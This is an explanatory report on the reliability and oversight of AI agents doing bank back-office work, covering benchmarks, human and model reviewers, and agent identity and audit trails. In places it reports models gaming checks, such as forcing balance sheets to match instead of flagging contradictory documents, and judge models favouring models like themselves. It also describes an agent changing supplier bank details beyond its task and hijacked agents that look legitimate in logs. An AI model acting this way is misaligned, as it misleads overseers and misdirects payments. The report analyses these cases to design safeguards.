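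The three best of 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost an average of 25% of the content. Most runs did not lose content steadily. A model would return the document almost intact several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. These sudden drops caused about 80% of the total loss. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19, 38% of runs had at least one such drop by the end. A supervisor who checked the first few edits could easily have concluded that the agent was safe.

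Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Altered entries are harder to catch with simple controls because they don't change the number of rows. Longer documents were also damaged more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) but only 60% of those ten times as long. Basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help, and GPT-5.4's final score was about three points lower with them.

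The 25% is most relevant to the spreadsheets that many back offices keep beside their main systems, where an agent may well rewrite a whole file to change one line. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on office documents, similarly reports that performance falls substantially as tasks require an agent to keep track of more earlier changes. The 25% should not be read as a forecast for a bank's ledger, because the core system keeps past entries and an agent normally adds new ones instead of rewriting the old. Microsoft, which employs the researchers, says in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools. The models are also improving fast. GPT-4o preserved 15% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 72%.

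### Books that agree and are still wrong

If the books and the bank statement differ by $500, the quickest way to make them agree is to post $500 to miscellaneous expenses, an entry accountants call a plug. Clerks use plugs too, but a careful clerk knows that an unexplained difference is sometimes the only sign of a missing payment.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize when they should not complete an accounting task. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were given 710 sets of invoices, bank statements and other documents, and had to write the journal entries and balance sheet for each set. In about a third of the sets, the documents contradicted each other, such as when an invoice's total did not match its lines. In those cases, the models were supposed to name the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

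On the sets without contradictions, the best model got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. Several models were much better at writing entries than at adding them up. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right 7% of the time, but the figure rose to 47% when ordinary software added up its entries. This weakness should matter little to a bank, because its ledger software adds up the entries.

The researchers then had software report the size of the gap whenever a model's balance sheet disagreed with its own entries, and let the model revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. However, smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictory documents. The feedback included only the gap in the totals, which probably led the models to close it when they should have questioned the documents.

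A bank could easily create the same problem. If an agent can only finish an item once the totals agree, the rule rewards entering a made-up figure to force a match. The bank would be safer letting the agent close an item as "unreconciled" and pass it to a person, and treating a sudden drop in the number of such items as suspicious.

Two records can also agree because both omit the same item. Benchek and colleagues describe a run in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the costs that a law firm had advanced for its clients. The firm's detailed list and general ledger both showed zero, and the model correctly reported that they matched. But the account should have included $23,500 in fees for outside attorneys, which the firm had recorded as its own expenses. The model had found the bills but never opened the document with instructions for how to treat them.

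An entry with the right account and amount can still cite the wrong document. Tumpati and colleagues checked entries of this kind that Gemini 3 Flash made on a smaller set of records, and found that 52% cited the wrong documents. Telling the model more firmly to cite its evidence made almost no difference. If two customers each owe a bank $5,000 and an agent credits one customer's payment to the other, the total is correct, but the customer who paid gets a reminder.

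### Right on average and right every time

An agent that completes 90% of its test runs may succeed on every task 90% of the time, or always succeed on some tasks and always fail on the others. The average doesn't distinguish them. Researchers therefore report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 90% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes is

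0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Pass@k measures the opposite extreme, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It shows what an agent is capable of, and pass^k shows what one can count on.

In the test by Benchek and colleagues, the highest pass@8 was 21.5% and the highest pass^8 was 2.6%, or about four of the 160 tasks. Mercor's summary on its own site, *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, presents this inconsistency as the main result, ahead of the model ranking.

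These results also show that the simple calculation with 0.9⁸ is wrong for real agents. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a pass^8 of 2.6% would require a success rate of about 63%, and the agent would solve practically every task at least once in eight tries. Yet all nine models failed 93 of the 160 tasks on every attempt. Repeated attempts share the same files, instructions and model, so whatever misleads the agent once is likely to mislead it again, as with the screen items that Xu and Wang's model kept misreading.

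For a set of tasks, pass^k is the average of pᵏ, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere between 43% and 90%. The table shows three such agents, with a consistency score in the last column. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines this score as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The score is 1 if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, even if it always fails.

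| How the agent reaches 90% | Pass^8 | Pass@8 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | Almost 100% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 80% | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

A bank pays each invoice only once, but it would still want to know which of these agents it had. Testing can reveal the kinds of invoice that the consistent agent in the last row never gets right, and the bank can send those to clerks. Running that agent twice on the same invoice would not expose an error, because it would fail both times. The less consistent agent in the first row could fail on any kind of invoice, but a second run would succeed on most of the invoices it got wrong, and the differing results would reveal the errors.

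Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Their measure of reliability combines an agent's consistency, its ability to cope with disturbances, and its ability to predict its own failures. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do the same task.

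Most models still performed well when the researchers made the agents' tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning hurt performance more. A bank that rewords an agent's instructions should therefore test the agent again, even if a clerk would understand both versions the same way.

The results on confidence matter for deciding which items to escalate. The researchers asked each agent after a task how sure it was of its answer. In recent models, the stated confidence is closer to the actual success rate. But an agent that says "90%" about every item and is right 90% of the time matches its success rate perfectly without helping a bank choose which items to check. To help with that, the agent has to be less confident about the items it gets wrong. Recent models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks but not on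 the research tasks, where some of the newest were worse than their predecessors.

When agents broke the airline's rules, they most often charged or refunded the wrong amount. Wrong amounts were rare in *Crypto Accounting Bench*, probably because the amount in a bookkeeping task is often printed on a document, while a refund has to be worked out from a fare and a policy. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 26 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an assistant, whose work a person approves, from an agent whose output is final. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if its output is final.

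### What the tests leave out

These tests are all too small to measure the error rates that matter in a payments centre. The test by Benchek and colleagues had 26 data-entry tasks, and an agent that got all of them right could still have a true error rate of 11%. The tests can distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, but not an agent with a 0.5% error rate from one with 0.1%.

High volume also pushes banks to spend less on each item. With a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 spent about $32 and met 55% of the criteria, but with a limit of $1 it met 12%. Under the same change, Muse Spark 1.1 fell only from 52% to 47%. A bank that picked the top model from a leaderboard and then capped its spending could end up with the model that performs worse under that cap.

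*APEX-Accounting* tested agents under easier conditions than those in most back offices. The agents had 91 tools for reading files, running code and using accounting software, and did not have to copy balances from decades-old terminals. The tasks excluded work in several currencies and anything that required asking a person a question, so they do not measure whether an agent escalates the right items. *Finch*, by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to real conditions with a test built from the spreadsheets and emails of the failed energy company Enron and of several financial institutions.

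A published score applies to one version of a model on one date. If a supplier updates the model, a bank can't assume that the old score still holds or that the new version fails on the same items. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time. A bank could keep a few thousand of its own past records with known answers and test every new version on them before it goes live.

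The tests also give each agent its own copy of the books. In a fleet sharing one ledger, two instances might both find a $9,000 payment with no invoice number and credit it to different customers before either sees the other's change, though each acted reasonably on the information it had. One set-up that Benchek and colleagues tried has a partial safeguard, in which an agent's helpers can read files at the same time but change them only one after another. This covers only the helpers of a single agent, so with 1,000 instances the ledger itself would have to lock a payment while one of them was working on it.

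## Experiments on people and models as checkers

Like BNY, banks mostly seem to check an agent's work by having a person compare the finished record with the customer's document. This is quicker than double data entry, but people are surprisingly bad at it.

### Comparing by eye or typing again

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed everything twice and corrected the mismatches, another typed everything once and compared the screen with the paper, and the third typed everything once without a systematic check. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry.

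These students were checking their own typing, which may be harder than checking someone else's. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues therefore came closer to a bank's situation in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019). They planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again much more accurate than visual checking. It was also more accurate than reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner, but it was slower than the other methods.

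Whenever students who entered data twice and compared the two versions got something wrong, they had made the versions match each other instead of the original, sometimes by adding a new error. An agent that posts a made-up expense to close a $500 gap does much the same. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

A bank could get some of this benefit by hiding the agent's answer until the reviewer has typed in the amount, date and country. If this added 20 seconds per record, the invented processing centre, where reviewers sample 3,000 records a day, would need about 17 more hours of review a day, or a little over two extra reviewers.

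### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

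When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them but can still let fewer through in total. In 1,000 bags, the people in the 2005 experiment would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and three of ten when they were rare. Likewise, a bank with a better agent should still end up with fewer errors, but its reviewers will contribute less to that result than their old catch rate suggests.

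The effect may be much stronger at very low rates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose reviewers caught payment errors at the same rates, and the bank replaced an agent that got 2% of records wrong with one that got 0.1% wrong. In 10,000 records, the old agent would make 200 errors and reviewers would miss 16, while the new one would make ten and reviewers would miss seven. Cutting the agent's error rate to a twentieth would only reduce the errors that reach customers by about half.

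This is an extrapolation, because reading a form field by field differs from searching a picture. A more specific objection comes from *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), which reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct if given the chance. Reviewing later work in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), Chen and Howe accept this for easy searches but report that the chance to correct a response made no difference in harder ones. An "Are you sure?" button might therefore help a reviewer who clicked too quickly past an absurd amount, but it would not help one who never noticed that the postcode was Australian.

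Reviewers who overlook errors also distort the bank's statistics. If they miss 30% of the errors in a sample, the error rate they report will be 30% too low.

Paying reviewers for accurate output doesn't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) writes the accuracy of reviewed work as

1 − p × (1 − q)

where p is the AI's error rate and q is the reviewer's chance of catching an error, which rises with effort. If the AI gets 10% of items wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors raises accuracy from 90% to 98%. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the same effort raises accuracy from 99.9% to 99.98%. A manager looking at the results can hardly tell this reviewer from one who approves everything. The paper proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers working grows without limit as the AI improves.

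### How much checking is worth paying for

At some point it makes sense to stop checking every item. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking no longer pays as

time to find an error / (cost if it escapes − cost of repairing it now)

with everything in minutes. If it takes a reviewer one minute on average to find an error that is there, and an escaped error takes 500 minutes more to sort out than one caught in time, the threshold is 0.2%. The invented centre's agents get 0.1% of records wrong, so checking all of them would waste money. But they get 15% wrong on invoices that put the day before the month, and there the formula recommends more than four minutes of checking per invoice. A payment of $50 million also deserves a check at a much lower error rate than one of $50, because the cost of an escaped error is so much higher.

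In Lijo's model, as long as the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of items that go out with errors. That share stays at the threshold because a sensible reviewer responds to a better AI by checking less.

The calculation depends on knowing the error rate, and trusting the AI too much wastes a lot of time. In Lijo's main example, errors take five minutes to find. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes per document, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone else usually bears that loss, so the reviewer will look efficient.

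### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how people check AI suggestions on a task close to back-office work. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables.

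People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. This pattern is bad for a bank because agents seldom mistype a digit and more often put the right amount in the wrong account.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer correct ones to wrong values, and accuracy hardly differed. Many approval screens also make rejecting more work than approving, requiring one click to approve a payment but a written reason to reject it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no measurable effect, though it was only £0.75.

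The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of trust in the machine from the difficulty of the task. The 31% may mostly reflect confusing rules. Participants who had expressed a favourable view of AI a week earlier did miss more errors, which suggests that trust played some part. Errors were also common in this experiment, since four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong. A bank's reviewers would have to contend with rare errors as well as their own trust in the machine.

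Reviewers can also reject correct work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and a group at the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification themselves and then saw an AI's advice. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. BNY's reviewers who sent back good work would fit this pattern. One reason may be that participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, as they would in double entry.

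Experience may make people better checkers. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing a task from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who have reason to hurry. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A former payments clerk would probably do better than the online workers, but how much better is unknown.

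The way an agent's work is displayed also affects how people review it. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that stated the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result. Its reviewers checked whether requests for court rulings against people who had not responded to a lawsuit met the legal requirements. They were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. Citations probably help because they take the reviewer straight to the evidence. A payment screen could do the same by showing the part of the invoice from which the agent took each field. This works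 only if the agent points to the right document, which Gemini 3 Flash often failed to do in the bookkeeping test by Tumpati and colleagues.

### Planting errors on purpose

To keep baggage screeners alert, airports use software that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results are too low have to take more training.

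*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students looking for rare letters. Adding images with known targets raised the share of other targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms remained rare. The students improved even when they weren't told which images were planted, apparently because targets seemed more common. Feedback also helped.

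The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When all the planted targets were of one type, students got better at finding that type but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most often. If a bank planted only swapped digits, its reviewers would probably get better at spotting those but still miss payments to the wrong supplier. The bank would do better to plant errors that agents have made, and it would have to keep adding new ones.

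Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double screening, in which two people look at every image and a third resolves disagreements. To keep the workload equal, they had only one person look at each real image in the planted condition. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they did not clearly get better at telling images with targets from those without. They also took 22.8 seconds to clear an image, up from 13.5. With only seven pairs of initial observers, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

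Simpler remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing searchers' responses and adding a second searcher. Only giving searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that also increased false alarms. Two searchers tend to miss the same targets, so people make correlated errors too.

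Becker and colleagues used 50 planted items for every 150 to 250 real ones. At that rate, the invented centre would plant 600 to 1,000 errors a day among the 3,000 sampled records. Reviewing the planted errors at two minutes each would take three to five more people. The bank would also have to keep all of them out of the ledger.

In return, the institution would learn its reviewers' catch rate, which ordinary approval records don't contain. With 600 planted errors a day, it could measure the whole group's rate daily to within about four percentage points. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted errors and found two real ones, the sample probably contained about three real errors. The measurement would also show whether coaching like BNY's had made reviewers miss more errors. The measured rate would still be somewhat higher than in ordinary work, because reviewers who see errors often are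 more alert than those who seldom do.

### How alike two models' mistakes are

A bank that wants one model to check another needs to know how similar their mistakes are. Simply counting how often they agree is misleading. Two models that each read 90% of invoices correctly, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. They match on 82% without having anything in common. A standard measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

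(observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of invoices, the result is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. When their error rates are equal, this result equals the correlation r between two readers' errors.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. This is a flaw for a bank, because if one model reads 3 April as 4 March and the other as 3 August, comparing them exposes the error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers count as fairly similar. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of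 the same accuracy would.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this rate averaged 60%, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, answered by 349 models, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

This share was only two to seven percentage points higher when both models came from the same developer, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and other features. Choosing another developer's model therefore reduces the similarity only a little. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A bank should therefore test the pair it plans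 to use on its own documents.

Models also give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key and found this bias even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable model from Meta 67%. A bank that uses a judge similar to its agent will underestimate the agent's error rate.

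Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. All of these models are now old, and the multiple-choice questions used to test them have only a few wrong answers each. An invoice amount can be wrong in many ways, so two models are less likely to agree on a wrong amount by accident. They may still make the same mistake when the document is misleading, as with an ambiguous date.

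### What a checking model overlooks

A model can also check a finished record for mistakes without producing its own version. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested such a checker on published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 83% of the mistakes it flagged in a separate set of papers.

The 83% would not hold for payments, because mistakes are much rarer in payment records than in papers. Suppose a checker finds 60% of the invented centre's 400 daily errors and wrongly flags only 1% of the correct records. It would raise about 4,240 flags a day, of which 240 would be real errors. Reviewers would need 141 hours a day to check them all, and because 94% would be false alarms, they would soon start dismissing flags without checking them.

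*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than wrong statements. The researchers changed what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it had and how they worded its instructions, and also let software optimise the instructions. None of these changes made the model usable for finding omissions in a single note. The physicians who reviewed patient messages also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. A bank's existing sequence-number check would catch some omissions.

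A checking model can also check less if it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had one AI review briefs drafted by another, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer was given the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let at least one wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used a single model with explicit costs for checking. Still, a bank would be wise to make its checker verify every important field rather than leave the amount of checking to the model.

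### Four ways to check a payment

The costs in the table are rough assumptions. An AI reading costs $0.19 and a scripted step costs $0.03, as in the medical-office test by Schulz and colleagues. A reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each record.

| Checker | Errors it catches | Errors it shares with the agent | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again | Slips that vary from one reading to the next | Most habitual misreadings | $0.19 |
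| Another developer's model | Such slips, and some of the agent's habitual misreadings | Ambiguous dates, omissions and other common weaknesses of models | $0.19 |
| Fixed rule or checksum | Whatever breaks the rule | None by habit, but it accepts any wrong value that fits the rule | Up to $0.03 |
| Person | Anything that conflicts with the document or with experience | Illegible originals, and answers accepted on trust | $1.00 |

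Software can apply rules at little cost and without fatigue. For example, it can check an international bank account number by rearranging it and dividing it by 97, which should leave a remainder of 1. Getting one digit wrong or swapping two neighbouring digits changes the remainder. But if the agent copies a valid account number from the wrong invoice, the payment passes the check. Similarly, a rule against invoices dated in the future would catch 5 April misread as 4 May, but not 3 April misread as 4 March.

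Running the same model again on all 400,000 records would cost $76,000 a day. If it repeats 60% of the agent's errors, it would expose 160 of the 400 errors, at $475 per error exposed. A different model that costs the same but repeats only 30% would expose 280, at $271 each. In both cases, people would have to resolve the disagreements.

Having people review every record would cost $400,000 a day and take almost 1,800 reviewers, more than the 1,000 clerks the agents replaced. If the reviewers caught 70% of the errors, each error found would cost over $1,400. But if they checked only the 2,000 invoices with the day written before the month, they would find 210 errors for less than $10 each.

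The sensible order is to run rule-based checks on every record, use a model from a different developer where an error would be expensive, and reserve human review for escalations, disagreements and risky groups of records. Reviewers should also keep sampling finished records at random.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance payments, supports keeping this ordinary review. The researchers' main assumption was that the AI would flag 80% of errors. When it flagged a smaller share, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if people also reviewed some unflagged cases. The combined approach suffered more when reviewers failed to correct a flagged error, because flagged cases got no further review. A bank could avoid this weakness by returning corrected payments to the pool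 that reviewers randomly sample.

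## Agent identities, audit trails and stopping a fleet

When a reviewer or a customer finds a wrong payment, the bank has to work out how it happened, which other payments have the same fault, and whether to stop the agents. How much of this it can do depends on earlier choices about how the agents log in and what the bank's systems record.

### One wrong account number under three designs

Suppose 300 of the example bank's 600 running copies read incoming orders, 200 repair faulty payments and 100 reconcile accounts. An importer in Ohio emails the bank two invoices from different Polish suppliers. A copy of the reading agent puts the second supplier's account number on the first supplier's payment. The number is valid, so it passes the checksum, and $48,000 goes to the wrong company. The unpaid supplier complains ten days later.

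In the simplest design, all 600 copies log in through one service account. The log shows that this account entered the number at 10:42. Investigators can see that the number doesn't match the invoice, but they can't tell whether a reading agent or a repair agent entered it. They also can't find the other payments that the same copy handled, because every copy's entries are logged under the same account.

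*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an old service account with broad permissions. The agent changes some suppliers' bank details while trying to fix data, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. Afterwards, the staff have only chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, which don't clearly show what happened.

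The incident is invented, but people do take such shortcuts. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US agency that develops technical standards, reports that people commonly share their own logins with agents. The log then attributes the agent's work to an employee. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, warned NIST that nobody reading such a log can tell the agent's work from the employee's.

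A second design gives each type of agent its own identity. The log now shows that a reading agent entered the number, but not which of the 300 copies did. The bank can also limit what each type may do, for example by letting reading agents draft payments but not release them.

In the third design, every task gets its own identity, which expires within minutes. The log shows that "reader-0417" entered the number, existed from 10:40 to 10:55, and handled 12 emails. Investigators can check the other 11 emails the same afternoon.

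| Question | One service account | One identity per type | One identity per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of agent entered the number? | Unknown | Reading agent | Reading agent |
| How many copies could have done it? | 600 | 300 | 1 |
| Which other emails did that copy handle? | Unknown | Unknown | 11 known emails |
| What stops if the bank withdraws the identity? | All 600 copies | 300 copies | One copy |
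| Do other copies make the same mistake? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row shows the limits of the third design. If the model tends to mix up invoices whenever an email has two attachments, all 300 reading agents have the fault. A bank that shut down reader-0417 and closed the case would leave the fault in the others. To find the other errors, investigators need to search for emails with two attachments, whichever agent read them.

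Short-lived identities also pile up. If each of the 600 copies got a new one every 15 minutes, the bank would create 18,000 in a 7.5-hour day, which would make its ratio of machine identities to employees even less informative. The bank would also need a record of which copy had held each expired identity. SpruceID, a company that makes digital credentials, suggested to NIST, as a compromise, that an agent keep a lasting identity for the audit trail and get short-lived permissions for each task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) would tie a unique, short-lived identity to the agent's code and model, so an investigator who had the identity could also look up the version.

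NIST has not settled whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put that question to the public in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They received over 600 responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but the project to demonstrate a working system was still being planned in November. They proposed three uses for it, office assistance, security and software development, and none resembles a fleet doing clerks' work. Galluzzo's post, published in August, calls for agents to have unique identifiers and their own credentials rather than shared logins. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

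### Who acts, and for whom

A log entry should also show on whose authority the agent acted. Many systems handle authority with tokens, small signed files that a program presents with each request. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way (known as RFC 8693) for a program to swap one token for another. For the reading agent, it could work like this:

1. The wire room's system holds a token that represents the wire room and its right to draft payments.
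2. The reading agent has a token that identifies it as reader-0417.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the bank's token service and asks for one that it can use in the payment system.
4. The service checks both tokens, and checks that this agent may act for the wire room. It then issues a new token that names the wire room as the subject and the agent in a field called "act", short for actor.

The central part of the new token looks like this:

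```
{
  "sub": "wire-room-ohio",
  "act": { "sub": "reader-0417" }
}
```

The payment system checks the token's signature and logs the names of both the agent and the wire room. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the wire room. Impersonation is simpler to set up, but the log then doesn't show whether the agent or the staff acted.

Now suppose the reading agent finds that a bank code is missing and starts a repair agent. The repair agent exchanges the token for a new one, in which it becomes the current actor and the reading agent moves down a level:

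```
{
  "sub": "wire-room-ohio",
  "act": {
    "sub": "repair-0093",
    "act": { "sub": "reader-0417" }
  }
}
```

The payment system can't rely on this history, even though it looks complete. A draft published by the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, points out that earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". If the bank distrusted a faulty reading agent and wanted to block every payment it had started, the standard would give the payment system no basis for doing so once a repair agent had taken over.

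The chain can also break if a system in the middle requests a new token and leaves out the reading agent. The history then begins with the repair agent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to prevent this. The draft, which has a co-author at JPMorgan Chase, lets a bank choose whether the next system receives the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, and whether the chain is only declared or can be verified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. Neither draft is a finished standard, so a bank that buys systems from several suppliers should send a test payment through all of them and check which names remain at the end.

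Delegation can also spread permissions too widely. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of technical designs, cryptographic methods can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has. But in some designs a model helps to choose the initial permissions. If the model selects permission to change any supplier's bank details when the task involves only one supplier, every agent down the chain could receive that broader permission. The survey also describes a design that keeps a history of each session to reject forbidden combinations of actions. A bank could use it to stop an agent from changing a supplier's account number and then paying that supplier, even if each step is allowed on its own.

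*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists what an outside party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action. The paper compares this delegation to letting a calendar app read one's calendar. The comparison works less well for a fleet, because a calendar's owner knows what the app is for, while a wire-room supervisor named in 400,000 records a day will have seen very few of them. Naming the wire room as the subject instead is more accurate, as long as the log has a separate field for anyone who approved the payment.

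### What a usable record holds

The identities are only part of what investigators need. For the misdirected payment, a usable record would look something like this:

| Item | Entry for the $48,000 payment | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email and both invoices | Whether the documents were clear |
| Model and instructions | Version of each | Which other payments went through the same versions |
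| Tool calls and results | Opened invoice A, opened invoice B, searched supplier list | Where the number could have come from |
| Output | Account number and amount entered | What has to be corrected |
| Identities | Reader-0417, for the Ohio wire room | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Approver | A name and the seconds spent, or "none" | Whether anyone looked |
| Time | Start and end of every step | What happened first |

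The software around the model should write this record. Investigators can't confirm from the model's own account that it searched the supplier list, but the list's log shows whether it did. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change past entries. Booth and colleagues ask how to make such logs tamper-proof. One common method is to store a short code with each entry, calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recalculate all the later codes, and the bank could detect the change by comparing them with copies of some codes kept elsewhere.

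A bad payment can look proper even in a tamper-proof log. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance describes compromised agents that approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. It recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with narrow permissions. This would limit what a hijacked agent could do, but each of its log entries would still show a valid login and a permitted action.

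The log is also large, though a bank can afford to store it. If each record involves 20 events, such as opening a file or looking up a code, the processing centre with 400,000 records a day produces 8 million events, or nearly 300 a second during a 7.5-hour day. At 2 kilobytes per event, this comes to 16 gigabytes a day. If five of the 20 events include a 200-kilobyte screenshot, the screenshots add 400 gigabytes a day, or about 100 terabytes in a year of 250 working days.

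At ten seconds per event, reading one day's log would take about 22,000 hours, or a day's work for nearly 3,000 people, three times as many as the clerks whom the agents replaced. Investigators will therefore only see the events they search for, so every system has to attach the same payment number to its entries about a given payment. An investigator can then find the 20 events for the $48,000 payment at once, instead of matching times across several logs in which hundreds of other events happened in the same second.

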